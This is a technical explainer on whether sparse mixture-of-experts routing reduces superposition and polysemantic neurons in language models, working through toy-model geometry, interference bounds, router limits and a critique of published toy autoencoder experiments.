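# Does sparse expert routing reduce superposition and polysemanticity?

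## What superposition, polysemanticity and expert routing are

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which some layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each piece of input. Large language models mostly consist of stacked transformer layers, each with a feed-forward network that processes each token (a word or part of a word) separately. A dense model uses all of that network's weights for every token. An MoE model replaces that network with a set of experts and a router, a small component that scores the experts for each token and selects those with the highest scores. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls MoE architectures the dominant choice for scaling language models, and *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) names Qwen3, Mixtral and Gemini as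 examples.

Developers adopted sparse expert routing to save computation, but it may also affect how well people can understand the resulting models. Interpretability researchers try to describe what each unit of a network responds to. In dense language models, this often fails for individual neurons because one neuron responds to several unrelated things. If routing leaves each unit with fewer features to represent, the many current language models that use it are easier to interpret than dense ones. But the mixing could also reappear in the router's choices or in the sum of the experts' outputs, in which case less mixing in the neurons would solve only part of the problem.

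### Features, superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space, the space of vectors that a layer can produce. The activation vector is then the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by its strength. The standard example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lies close to the vector for "queen". Some features don't fit this picture. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some language models place days and months on circles, which need two dimensions each.

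Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, so representing a third feature forces some directions to overlap. This overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout of one feature also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active. Shi and colleagues also require that some decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Without this requirement, a network that garbled its inputs would count as having superposition.

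Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in networks small enough to draw. Their model compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a bias, and the ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called the feature sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with each feature's error weighted by an importance that the experimenters assign.

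A model with five features and two dimensions represents more features as they become rarer. When all five are always active, the model gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents the four most important features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

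The overlap of two unit-length directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which in the pentagon is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for non-neighbours. Each feature has two neighbours and two non-neighbours, so its interference, the sum of its squared overlaps with the others, is 1.5. The total over all five features is 7.5, and Shi and colleagues show that no other arrangement of five unit-length directions in a plane has a smaller total. Elhage and colleagues also define a feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. For unit-length directions, this is 1/(1 + the feature's interference). Each feature in the pentagon therefore has a dimensionality of 1/2.5, or two fifths, and the five together add up to the two dimensions available.

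### Why rare features can share space cheaply

A purely linear model never gains from superposition, because every overlap adds to its error. The ReLU changes the sum. When exactly one feature is active, at full strength, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as

$$\sum_i I_i\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\bigr)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first term falls as the model represents more features. The second is interference, and with zero bias a negative overlap contributes nothing to it. In the pentagon the two large overlaps of −0.81 therefore cost nothing, and a slightly negative bias can trim the two of 0.31, though it also weakens the genuine signals.

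The remaining error occurs when several features are active together. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently present (value 1) with probability $p$. The network stores the first minus the second, so a positive number means the first is present and a negative number means the second is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the decoder outputs zero for both. The expected squared error is $2p^2$. If the network instead gives the whole dimension to the first feature and always treats the second as absent, the expected squared error is $p$. Sharing the dimension therefore gives one-fiftieth of the error at $p = 0.01$, but has no advantage once $p$ reaches one half. A linear readout of the same number explains at most half the variance of either feature, however rare they are, so a low score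 from a linear probe does not show that a feature is missing.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) have since proved part of this account in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*. They derive upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss for a family of activation functions, and the bounds are tight when features are very sparse.

How well features can be recovered also depends on which ones occur together. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane allow exact recovery of three non-negative features when only one is active. If all three are equally active, the directions sum to zero and no decoder can distinguish that input from an empty one. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues therefore tend to place co-occurring features at right angles and mutually exclusive features in opposite directions. This is relevant to routed networks because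 the router determines which inputs, and so which features, reach the same expert.

Elhage and colleagues also found that a toy model switches abruptly between ways of handling a feature, which they compared to phase changes in physics. They gave the model two features and one dimension, then varied how rare the features were and how important the second one was. The model either dropped the second feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the dimension to itself. The abrupt switches made them hope that a network could be free of superposition altogether, but they warned that it was very unclear what would generalise from toy models to real networks.

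### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to one. The requirement that the concepts be unrelated comes from the definition in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). Under that definition, a neuron that fires for several breeds of dog is not polysemantic. Superposition is one of several causes of polysemantic neurons.

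If two features each lie along the axis of a different neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back restores the original code. Shi and colleagues use this example to show that polysemanticity, unlike overlap between features, depends on the choice of axes. They also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough dimensions to give each feature its own. In these networks, random initialisation can still start several features on the same neuron, and training can leave them there.

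According to an appendix in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of individual neurons in language models, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable when there are more features than neurons, but they can also occur without superposition.

Whether neurons are likely to line up with features depends on the architecture. An activation function such as ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately, which makes the axes for those units special. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream, the vector that each transformer layer reads from and adds to, has no such axes, so there is little reason to expect any one of its coordinates to mean something by itself.

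Studies of MoE models differ in which of the two properties they measure. Chaudhari and colleagues measure feature overlap in toy models whose feature directions are known, and explicitly use "more monosemantic" to mean less superposition. Herbst and colleagues test how well one or a few neurons predict a concept in released language models, and infer from the result that superposition is reduced. Either finding could hold without the other. Features might overlap less and still be spread over many neurons, or the same number of features might line up better with the neurons.

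### One token through a mixture-of-experts layer

The layer receives a vector $x$ for the current token. The router multiplies it by a learned matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert, which yields a score $s_i(x)$ for each of the $E$ experts. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer keeps the $k$ experts with the largest. Each selected expert $f_i$ computes its output from the full vector $x$. The layer output is the weighted sum

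$$y=\sum_{i\in T(x)} g_i(x)\,f_i(x),\qquad g_i(x)=\frac{\exp s_i(x)}{\sum_{j}\exp s_j(x)},$$

where $T(x)$ is the set of selected experts. The model then adds $y$ to the residual stream.

Designs differ in which experts the denominator sums over. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes a version that sums over all $E$ experts, while *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) sums over only the selected ones. Both versions select the same experts but weight them differently. With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k = 2$, the first version gives the two selected experts weights of 0.64 and 0.24, and the second gives them 0.73 and 0.27.

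Inside an expert, the usual computation is

$$a=\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x,\qquad f_i(x)=W_{\text{down}}a.$$

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The $m$ entries of the vector $a$ are the expert neurons, where $m$ is the expert width. The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ then combines them into a vector as wide as the residual stream.

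A layer thus stores $Em$ expert neurons and computes $km$ of them on any one token. Likewise, a model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses on one token. The standard MoE that Mankash and colleagues trained as a baseline has 768 experts of width 8 in each layer and runs 38 of them, so each layer computes 304 of its 6,144 expert neurons per token. The model stores 363.7 million parameters, compared with 103.5 million in their dense model, but does only about 3% more arithmetic per token. A comparison of routed and dense models of "the same size" can therefore mean that they match in total parameters or in active parameters.

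The ratio $k/E$ is the routing sparsity, which Chaudhari and colleagues call network sparsity. Despite the name, a smaller ratio means sparser routing. Herbst and colleagues give a ratio of 0.25 for Mixtral-8x7B and about 0.06 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. According to Lasy and colleagues, typical models have between 8 and 128 experts per layer, and sparse MoE models can use as little as 2 to 15% of their parameters per input.

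Left to itself, training tends to collapse onto a few experts, because an expert that receives no tokens receives no training either. The common remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra term in the training objective. Chaudhari and colleagues give the standard form, here with $E$ for the number of experts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}=\alpha E\sum_{e=1}^{E} f_e P_e.$$

Here $f_e$ is the fraction of the batch that goes to expert $e$, $P_e$ is the average probability that the router assigns to it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty (0.01 in their experiments). With one active expert per token, the term equals $\alpha E$ when the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1, and falls to $\alpha$ when the spread is even. The formula contains nothing about the content of the tokens. It favours an even spread even when an uneven one would suit the data better, so it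 can influence what an expert ends up processing.

### Where mixing can be measured

Researchers can look for mixed concepts in several parts of an MoE layer, including expert neurons, whole experts and routing decisions. An expert neuron is the nearest equivalent of a neuron in a dense network. Herbst and colleagues treat each whole expert as a single module and ask whether one short description covers what it does. Lasy and colleagues study routing decisions. They call routing monosemantic if a single concept or domain explains when the router picks an expert, and polysemantic if the explanation needs several unrelated ones.

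The last place is the layer output, whose components are the output coordinates. Mankash and colleagues point out that routing controls which experts run but not where they write. Every selected expert contributes to every output coordinate, so two experts with different specialities can still write to the same part of the representation. A layer could therefore have monosemantic neurons inside its experts and still have highly mixed output coordinates. A mixed output coordinate is weaker evidence of superposition than a mixed expert neuron, because the residual stream has no privileged basis.

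In a trained language model nobody knows the true features, so researchers have to estimate them, and the common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a separate small network, trained on activations collected from the model under study. An encoder maps each activation vector to a much longer vector $z$ in which only a few entries are non-zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, one per entry:

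$$z=\sigma\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\bigr),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The function $\sigma$ enforces sparsity; in the Top-K variant that Lasy and colleagues use, it keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The entries of $z$ are called latents because they have not yet been shown to match features the model uses. An SAE can split one feature into several latents. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Korznikov and colleagues, which found that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Claims about MoE models that rely on SAE latents are uncertain for the same reasons.

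### The 2022 suggestion about experts

The idea that routing might reduce superposition goes back to the toy-model paper. Elhage and colleagues argued that packing features together helps if a model is limited by its number of neurons, but that the real limit is computation. In a dense network, adding neurons also adds computation. An MoE model can hold many more neurons for a similar amount of computation because, for example, neurons for German text need not run on French text. In the extreme case where only active neurons require computation, a polysemantic neuron could be split into a dedicated neuron for each feature without adding any computation. Elhage and colleagues concluded that MoE models should have less superposition. They supported this with a preliminary comparison but, as Shi and colleagues note, gave neither a protocol nor numbers for it.

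They added, in parentheses, that superposition might explain why MoE models had "not proven more effective" when the case for them looked so compelling. That 2022 remark is dated now that the design has become standard, but the prediction about superposition is still relevant. Shi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they had not found a direct empirical test of it, although by then Chaudhari and colleagues had studied it in toy autoencoders with routed experts, and Herbst and colleagues had compared neurons in released models.

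## Why routing might reduce interference, and what it costs

The 2022 argument was about computation. If a neuron that doesn't run uses no compute, a model can give more features a neuron of their own within the same compute budget. Chaudhari and colleagues add a geometric argument that routing splits the features into groups that can't interfere with each other. Readers can check both arguments by hand on a small example.

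### Neurons that cost nothing when idle

Suppose one neuron responds to two independent features, each active on 10% of inputs. The neuron fires on 19% of inputs, while two dedicated neurons would fire on 10% each, or 20% in total. If only neurons that fire used compute, splitting the shared neuron would require one extra percentage point of firing. That point corresponds to the 1% of inputs that contain both features, where the shared neuron would have mixed them up. For features active on 1% of inputs, the increase shrinks to a hundredth of a percentage point. A preliminary comparison by Elhage and colleagues is consistent with this. They measured how much each arrangement reduced the loss per activation, and found that superposition was not optimal by that measure but became as good as dedicated dimensions asymptotically.

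In a real MoE layer, however, the neurons of an expert run together or not at all. Elhage and colleagues therefore added the condition that idle neurons have to come in blocks. The German neurons in their example meet this condition, but features that are active independently of each other meet it less well. If an expert holds five such features, each active on 10% of inputs, at least one is active on 41% of inputs, so the expert is needed about four times as often as any one of its features.

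Idle experts also add some computation, because the router has to score them. Su, Gong and colleagues (2026) include the router's weights in their count in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, a theoretical analysis of how routing divides up the input space. With $E$ experts and inputs of dimension $d$, the router has $Ed$ weights, and the layer uses all of them on every input. This is negligible for a few wide experts, but not for a very large number of narrow ones.

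### Fewer partners, the same total interference

Chaudhari and colleagues set out the geometric argument in an appendix. A dense layer has one weight matrix, so any feature can overlap with any other. In a routed layer, each expert has its own matrix, so a feature assigned to one expert shares space only with the other features assigned to that expert. They conclude that far fewer features interfere with each one, which reduces the pressure to represent features in superposition.

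Routing reduces the number of features that each feature can interfere with, but it need not reduce the total interference. For example, suppose a dense layer with 8 dimensions represents 20 features, each with a direction of unit length. Each feature can interfere with 19 others. If the same features are split among four experts, with 2 dimensions and 5 features each, a feature can interfere with only the 4 others in its expert. Both layouts have 8 dimensions in total and 2.5 features per dimension.

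The least possible interference follows from a bound on squared overlaps, which Shi and colleagues derive from the eigenvalues of the table of overlaps between all pairs of directions. For $n$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, every diagonal entry of this table is 1, so the eigenvalues add up to $n$. At most $m$ of them are non-zero, because the vectors span at most $m$ dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and this is smallest when $m$ eigenvalues all equal $n/m$. Hence

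$$\sum_{i,j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2\;\ge\; m\left(\frac{n}{m}\right)^2=\frac{n^2}{m}.$$

Each vector's overlap with itself contributes 1 to this sum, or $n$ altogether. Subtracting these and dividing by $n$ gives the average interference per feature, which is at least

$$\frac{n}{m}-1.$$

This minimum is 20/8 − 1 = 1.5 for the dense layer and 5/2 − 1 = 1.5 for each expert, where the pentagon reaches it. The two values are equal because the minimum depends only on the number of features per dimension, which stays the same when both features and dimensions are divided by four.

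| Layer | Dimensions stored | Dimensions run per input | Features per dimension | Possible partners | Minimum average interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8 | 8 | 2.5 | 19 | 1.5 |
| Four experts, one active | 8 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Dense | 2 | 2 | 10 | 19 | 9 |

The last row compares the layers at equal active size. Compared with a dense layer with 2 dimensions, routing cuts the load from 10 features per dimension to 2.5, and the minimum interference from 9 to 1.5. (A trained dense layer would probably drop most of the features rather than represent them all with an interference of 9.) The whole improvement comes from the six extra dimensions that the routed layer stores, which routing lets it use with little extra compute.

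The bound applies to a readout that uses the feature directions themselves. A linear readout with its own weights can do better, but this doesn't give either layer an advantage. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, Shi and colleagues show that the minimum total error falls from $n(n-m)/m$ to $n-m$, in units of that variance. The error falls from 30 to 12 in the dense layer and from 7.5 to 3 in each expert, so the four experts also total 12 if all of them run.

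With fewer partners, each overlap has to be larger to produce the same total interference. If an interference of 1.5 is spread evenly over 19 partners, each overlap is about 0.28, and over 4 partners it is about 0.61. But a smaller group is more often entirely inactive. If the features are independent and each is active on 10% of inputs, an active feature has at least one active partner 86% of the time among 19 others, and 34% of the time among 4. Interference inside an expert is therefore rarer but stronger. Which is worse depends on the readout, because a slightly negative bias can remove many small positive overlaps but not a large one.

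A dense layer can make the same partition by giving each group of five features its own plane, with all four planes at right angles. The table of overlaps is then identical to that of the four experts. Elhage and colleagues found arrangements of this kind in trained dense toy models, where features formed small groups with no interference between groups. They suggested that the models may learn this arrangement because interference from many features at once could be very harmful. Routing adds the ability to skip three of the four planes.

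### Features that occur together

The damage from an overlap also depends on which features are active, so the equal weighting used so far is a simplification. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that a weighted sum of squared overlaps mainly determines the loss in toy models with strong superposition. One simple choice is to weight each overlap between two features by the probability that the second is active when the first is. This ignores the false readings that an active feature causes on inactive ones, though a ReLU removes some of them.

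At equal total size, routing can reduce interference when the features that share an expert rarely occur together. With independent features active on 10% of inputs, the weighted interference is 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 per feature in both 8-dimensional layers. Suppose instead that when a feature is active, each of the four others in its expert is active only 1% of the time, while the 15 features in other experts are each still active 10% of the time. The weighted interference then drops to 0.015 inside the experts, compared with about 0.12 in a dense layer that spreads its overlaps evenly over all 19 other features.

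This advantage is over a dense layer that ignores which features occur together. A dense layer that placed the same four groups in four separate planes would also reach 0.015, and dense toy models do tend to overlap features that exclude each other. The routed layer reaches 0.015 while running 2 dimensions instead of 8.

But top-1 routing runs only one expert per input, so if two active features belong to different experts, the layer processes one and loses the other. Features that occur together therefore need to share an expert for the layer to process both, but need to be in different experts to avoid interfering. In the example above, suppose the five features of each expert never occur together and the four groups are independent. Each expert then has an active feature on half of all inputs, and 69% of inputs need two or more experts.

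Results are little better for independent features. With 20 of them, each active 10% of the time, 12% of inputs have no active feature, 27% have one and about 61% have two or more. Two randomly chosen features share an expert with probability 4/19, or 21%, and three do with probability 3.5%. So 54% of inputs contain features from at least two experts, and a top-1 layer can't fully process them.

To see how large the errors are, suppose that every group of five features forms a pentagon, the biases are zero and two features are active at full strength. A single active feature causes spurious readings of 0.31 on its two neighbours, for a squared error of 0.19. If the two active features are in different groups, this error occurs twice in the dense layer with four planes, for a total of 0.38. In the top-1 layer it occurs once, but the other feature is lost entirely, so the total is 1.19. If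 the two features are in the same group, both layers have the same error, which is 0.19 when the features are neighbours in the pentagon and 1.69 when they are not.

Running more experts recovers some of the loss. With two active experts, 19% of inputs need more experts than the layer runs, down from 54% with one, but the layer then computes 4 of its 8 dimensions. With four active experts it computes all 8, so routing no longer saves any computation.

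Rarer features interfere less only if there aren't also more of them. When each of the 20 features is active on 1% of inputs, fewer than 2% of inputs have two or more active features. With 2,000 features, each active on 0.1% of inputs, the average input again has two active features, and 59% of inputs have at least two. Language is probably closer to the second case, because even a single word has a grammatical role and belongs to some language, in addition to anything else the model represents about it.

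Features can also come in bundles that are active together, such as the features typical of one topic. Giving each bundle its own expert avoids losing features, but five features that are often active together need five dimensions to stay orthogonal. A dense layer with eight dimensions can provide them, while an expert with two can't. Elhage and colleagues trained a larger dense model on two such bundles and found that the features within each bundle were nearly orthogonal, although the model as a whole was still in superposition. They called this a local almost-orthogonal basis. For bundled features, a dense layer therefore has a geometric advantage over experts of the same total size, although it does more computation.

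### Which inputs a linear router can group together

The examples so far assume that the router can send each feature to its assigned expert. A linear router is limited in what it can group. With one active expert and no biases, expert $i$ receives the input $x$ when its score beats every other score:

$$(w_i-w_j)\cdot x>0\quad\text{for every } j\neq i,$$

where $w_i$ now stands for expert $i$'s row of the router matrix. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number leaves all of these inequalities true. If two inputs both satisfy them, so does any weighted average of the two. The inputs that reach one expert therefore form a convex cone, a region that starts at the origin and has no dents.

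Chaudhari and colleagues use this to define when an expert "occupies" a feature. If an expert receives an input containing only that feature at one strength, it receives such inputs at every strength. Convexity also means that if an expert receives feature A alone and feature B alone, it also receives every input containing only A and B.

An expert does not necessarily receive every input containing a feature it occupies. Suppose that expert 1's score is the strength of A and expert 2's score is the strength of B. If A is at 0.5, the layer sends the input to expert 1 when B is at 0.4 and to expert 2 when B is at 0.6. Whether expert 1 processes A therefore depends on the strength of B, which may be unrelated to A.

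The cone picture no longer holds when more than one expert runs, because an expert's score then only needs to be among the $k$ highest. As Su and colleagues show, the inputs that select a particular set of $k$ experts still form a convex region, but a single expert belongs to many such sets, and its full region is the union of those sets' regions, which is not convex in general.

They illustrate this with three experts, two of them active for each input. The router rows are unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with the first along the positive horizontal axis. Expert 1 is idle only when its score is the lowest, which happens in a 120-degree wedge centered on the negative horizontal axis, so it runs on the remaining 240 degrees. It receives both (−0.1, 1) and (−0.1, −1), ranking second each time. It does not receive their average, (−0.1, 0), because it scores −0.1 there and the other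 two score 0.05. Scaling an input still doesn't change the selection, but averaging two inputs that an expert receives can now produce one that it doesn't. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore warn that their account of experts occupying features may not hold for $k$ above 1.

If each router score includes a bias, as in Su and colleagues' formulation, scaling up an input can change which expert receives it, even when only one expert is active. The region of inputs sent to each expert is still convex, but it need not be a cone.

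### One expert for every combination

If the number of experts is unlimited, top-1 routing can in principle avoid superposition altogether. For inputs with at most $a$ active features out of $n$, Chaudhari and colleagues construct one expert for every possible set of $a$ features. Each expert has at least $a$ dimensions, so it can give each feature in its set its own dimension. The router sends each input to an expert whose set includes all the input's active features, even if there are fewer than $a$, and that expert reconstructs the input exactly.

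The number of experts is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{a}$. (The appendix gives $\binom{n}{m}$, which is the same only when the expert width $m$ equals $a$.) This comes to 190 experts for 20 features with at most two active, and 75,287,520 for 100 features with at most five active.

These experts avoid overlap very inefficiently. In the smaller case, they store 380 dimensions, although a dense layer with 20 could already give each feature its own. In the larger case, a linear router reading 100 inputs would need about 7.5 billion multiplications to score all the experts, while the selected expert would need about a thousand. Choosing which expert to run therefore uses up the computation saved by leaving the others idle.

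The construction also spreads each feature across many experts. With 20 features, each one appears in 19 experts. With 100 features and sets of five, each appears in 3,764,376. No dimension inside an expert mixes features, but the expert as a whole represents a set of features that may be unrelated. Someone looking for one feature would have to find it in every expert that contains it.

The router is the harder problem. Chaudhari and colleagues define it as a test of whether the set of active features equals the expert's set, and this test is not linear. But if the features are non-negative and the router reads them directly, a linear router can still pick the right expert when exactly $a$ features are active. It scores each expert by summing the features in that expert's set, and the expert for the active features gets the highest score.

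A linear router without biases can't group inputs by their active features once features can be negative. The inputs $x$ and $-x$ have the same active features and should go to the same expert, but their scores have opposite signs, so the highest-scoring expert for $x$ is the lowest-scoring one for $-x$. The cone property leads to the same conclusion, because a convex region that contains both inputs must also contain their average, which is zero, where all the scores are tied.

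Allowing more than one active expert makes the construction much smaller. A layer with 20 one-dimensional experts, one per feature, can form the same 190 combinations by activating two at a time. Su and colleagues identify this binomial growth in the number of expert sets as the main source of an MoE layer's expressive power. If the router has direct access to the features, each expert's score can be the strength of its feature, though the router weights would still rescale the two outputs. This design is close to the extreme case that Elhage and colleagues imagined, in which every feature has its own neuron and the model computes only the active ones.

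In a transformer, however, the router reads the residual stream, where features may already overlap. Suppose the stream represents five features as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, and two that are not neighbours are active at full strength. Their sum is the same vector that the feature between them would produce if it were active alone at a strength of 0.62. No router can tell these two inputs apart, so it can't choose the right experts for both. Giving every feature its own expert removes the overlap inside the experts, but the choice of experts still depends on features that overlap in the residual stream.

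## Toy autoencoders with routed experts

Chaudhari and colleagues tested the idea in models small enough for them to calculate every overlap between features exactly. They replaced the single hidden layer of Elhage and colleagues' dense autoencoder with several experts and a router.

The inputs follow the dense original. Each of the $n$ features in $x$ is zero with probability $S$, and the fraction of inputs on which it is active, $1-S$, is its feature density. The router selects $k$ experts, and each selected expert $e$ compresses the full list of feature values to $m$ numbers and rebuilds it, using the same matrix in both directions:

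$$h^e=W^e x,\qquad x'^e=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl((W^e)^\top h^e+b^e\bigr),\qquad x'=\sum_{e\in T(x)} w_e\,x'^e.$$

The weights $w_e$ are the softmax values of the selected experts, rescaled to sum to one. The training loss is the importance-weighted reconstruction error used in the dense original.

The router in this study takes the feature values themselves as input, unlike a transformer's router. The study can therefore detect feature mixing inside experts, but not mixing that starts in the router's input.

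When only one expert runs, the formula rescales its weight to exactly 1, whatever the router's scores are. A small change to the router then changes the output only if it switches an input to a different expert, and those switches provide no gradient. If the code follows the formula, reconstruction error can't train a top-1 router, so the router would keep its starting weights unless another loss term changed them. A load-balancing loss could do that, but Chaudhari and colleagues left it out of their main interference measurements.

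### What the study counts as monosemantic

The first measure is the interference of feature $i$ inside expert $e$, which is the sum of $(\hat W_i^e\cdot W_j^e)^2$ over all other features $j$. Here $W_i^e$ is the direction of feature $i$ in that expert and $\hat W_i^e$ is the same direction scaled to unit length. The second is the feature dimensionality of Elhage and colleagues, calculated for each expert:

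$$D_i^e=\frac{\lVert W_i^e\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i^e\cdot W_j^e)^2}.$$

It is 0 for a feature that the expert ignores and 1 for a feature that shares its dimension with no other.

The third measure, features per dimension, summarises a whole layer:

$$F=\frac1k\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}.$$

The term $\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions in expert $e$. The length is near 1 for a represented feature and near 0 for an ignored one, so the sum roughly counts the features the expert represents. Dividing by $m$ gives features per dimension for one expert, and $p_e$ weights each expert by how much the router uses it. A value above 1 means the layer is in superposition.

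None of these measures depends on whether features line up with neurons, because rotating all the directions in an expert together leaves every length and overlap the same. The hidden layer also has no activation function, so nothing in the model makes alignment more likely. Chaudhari and colleagues define monosemantic features in their background section as those well aligned with individual neurons, but they test only for overlap in their experiments.

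### Twenty features in six dimensions

The first comparison uses 20 features, each active on 10% of inputs and each 30% less important than the one before. The dense model has 6 hidden dimensions. The routed model also stores 6, split evenly among three experts, and runs one expert per input. Chaudhari and colleagues report that the two models represent roughly the same number of features at similar lengths, but the experts have far less interference. They also report that the feature dimensionalities add up to about the number of stored dimensions in both kinds of model.

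These findings are difficult to reconcile. Suppose each model represents 12 features at unit length, and their dimensionalities add up to 6. The average dimensionality is then one half in both models. A unit-length feature has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + its interference), so the average interference is 1 if the features share the space evenly, and more if they don't. With equal numbers of features, the experts can have less interference on average than the dense model only if the dense model divides its space less evenly than they do.

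Another possible explanation is that the experts store duplicate features. Inputs that contain the most important feature can reach any of the three experts, so storing it is useful in each one. In the extreme case, all three experts would store the same two features at right angles. Interference would then be zero and the dimensionalities would add up to 6, as in an efficiently packed layer, but the layer would represent only two distinct features. Distinguishing between the explanations would require counting distinct features across experts and comparing the interference of the same features in both models.

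### Spreading twenty dimensions over more experts

The main experiment uses 100 equally important features and varies how rare they are. All four models have 20 hidden dimensions in total but divide them differently.

| Model | Expert width $m$ | Active experts $k$ | Dimensions run per input | Parameters with router and biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | 1 | 20 | 2,100 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2,800 |
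| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6,000 |

The dense model had the most features per dimension, and the number fell with each increase in expert count. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that features become more monosemantic as the number of experts grows.

The dense model also had the lowest loss at every level of sparsity, averaged over five runs. The gap was about 0.03 to 0.08 and narrowed as the number of experts increased. Chaudhari and colleagues call it negligible, but that depends on whether the losses are averaged or summed over features. When each feature is active on 10% of inputs, a baseline that always outputs each feature's average value has an expected squared error of 0.031 per feature, or 3.1 over all 100. If the reported losses are averages, a gap of 0.03 would be about as large as the baseline's entire error. If they are sums, the gap would be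 1 to 3% of the baseline's error. At a density of 1%, the baseline's summed error is only 0.33, and a gap of 0.03 would be about a tenth of it. The accompanying plot shows the logarithm of the loss, so the gap may instead be a difference in log loss.

The rows differ in more than expert count. Experts also get narrower, more of them run at once, and the routed models run only a quarter or a fifth of the dimensions that the dense model runs. Expert width matters on its own. In an expert with one dimension, any two feature directions are either identical or opposite, and features that share a direction can't be distinguished. Such an expert can usefully hold about two features, one in each direction, regardless of how many other experts the model has. If top-1 routers don't learn, the 4-expert model also differs from the other two in having a router that keeps its initial weights.

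Every model in the table has 2,000 weights in the matrices that compress and rebuild the input, but the models differ in total parameters. Each expert also has its own bias for each of the 100 features, and the router has 100 weights per expert. The last column includes these. The 20-expert model has nearly three times as many parameters as the dense one, which may partly explain why its loss comes closest.

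### Cleaner storage or fewer features

Chaudhari and colleagues measure features per dimension, and all their models store 20 dimensions. If the router uses the experts equally and one expert runs at a time, multiplying features per dimension by 20 gives the total number of features represented, with duplicates counted each time. A lower number of features per dimension then means fewer features, although the researchers describe the result as the same number of features, represented more monosemantically.

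Unequal use of the experts is the one way around this. Take a dense model that represents 40 features in 20 dimensions, or 2 per dimension, and four experts of 5 dimensions each that together also represent 40. Suppose one expert holds 5 features and receives 80% of the inputs, while the other three share the remaining features and inputs. The average weighted by use is then 1.27 features per dimension. Without a load-balancing loss, use could well be this uneven. But the busy expert then handles most inputs with only 5 of the 20 dimensions, and the lower average is weak evidence of how the layer as a whole stores its features.

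The loss gap also suggests that the experts keep less information. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the dense model's lower loss to its greater superposition. Superposition can lower the loss only by letting a model represent features it would otherwise drop, since overlap itself adds error. A useful control would be a dense model restricted to the same number of features as the routed one. If that dense model had equally little interference, the routed model's low interference would come from dropping features rather than from sorting them among experts.

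When an expert drops features, researchers have fewer to disentangle in it. But this is a weaker result than the 2022 prediction that a routed model could dedicate a neuron to each feature that a dense model has to represent in superposition. The same question comes up outside toy models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two small language models with equal active parameters and found considerably fewer features unique to the routed model than to the dense one.

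### Dividing by the number of active experts

The formula for features per dimension has another problem, which affects only models that run more than one expert per input. The factor $1/k$ is correct if $p_e$ is the probability that the router selects expert $e$. The router selects $k$ experts for each input, so these probabilities add up to $k$, and dividing by $k$ turns the sum into an average. Chaudhari and colleagues call $p_e$ the expected probability that an expert is used, but in the same sentence they define it as the average gate weight after rescaling. Those weights sum to one for every input, as they do in the layers of Mankash and colleagues, so their averages also sum to one. The sum in the formula is then already an average, and dividing it by $k$ makes the result too small by a factor of $k$.

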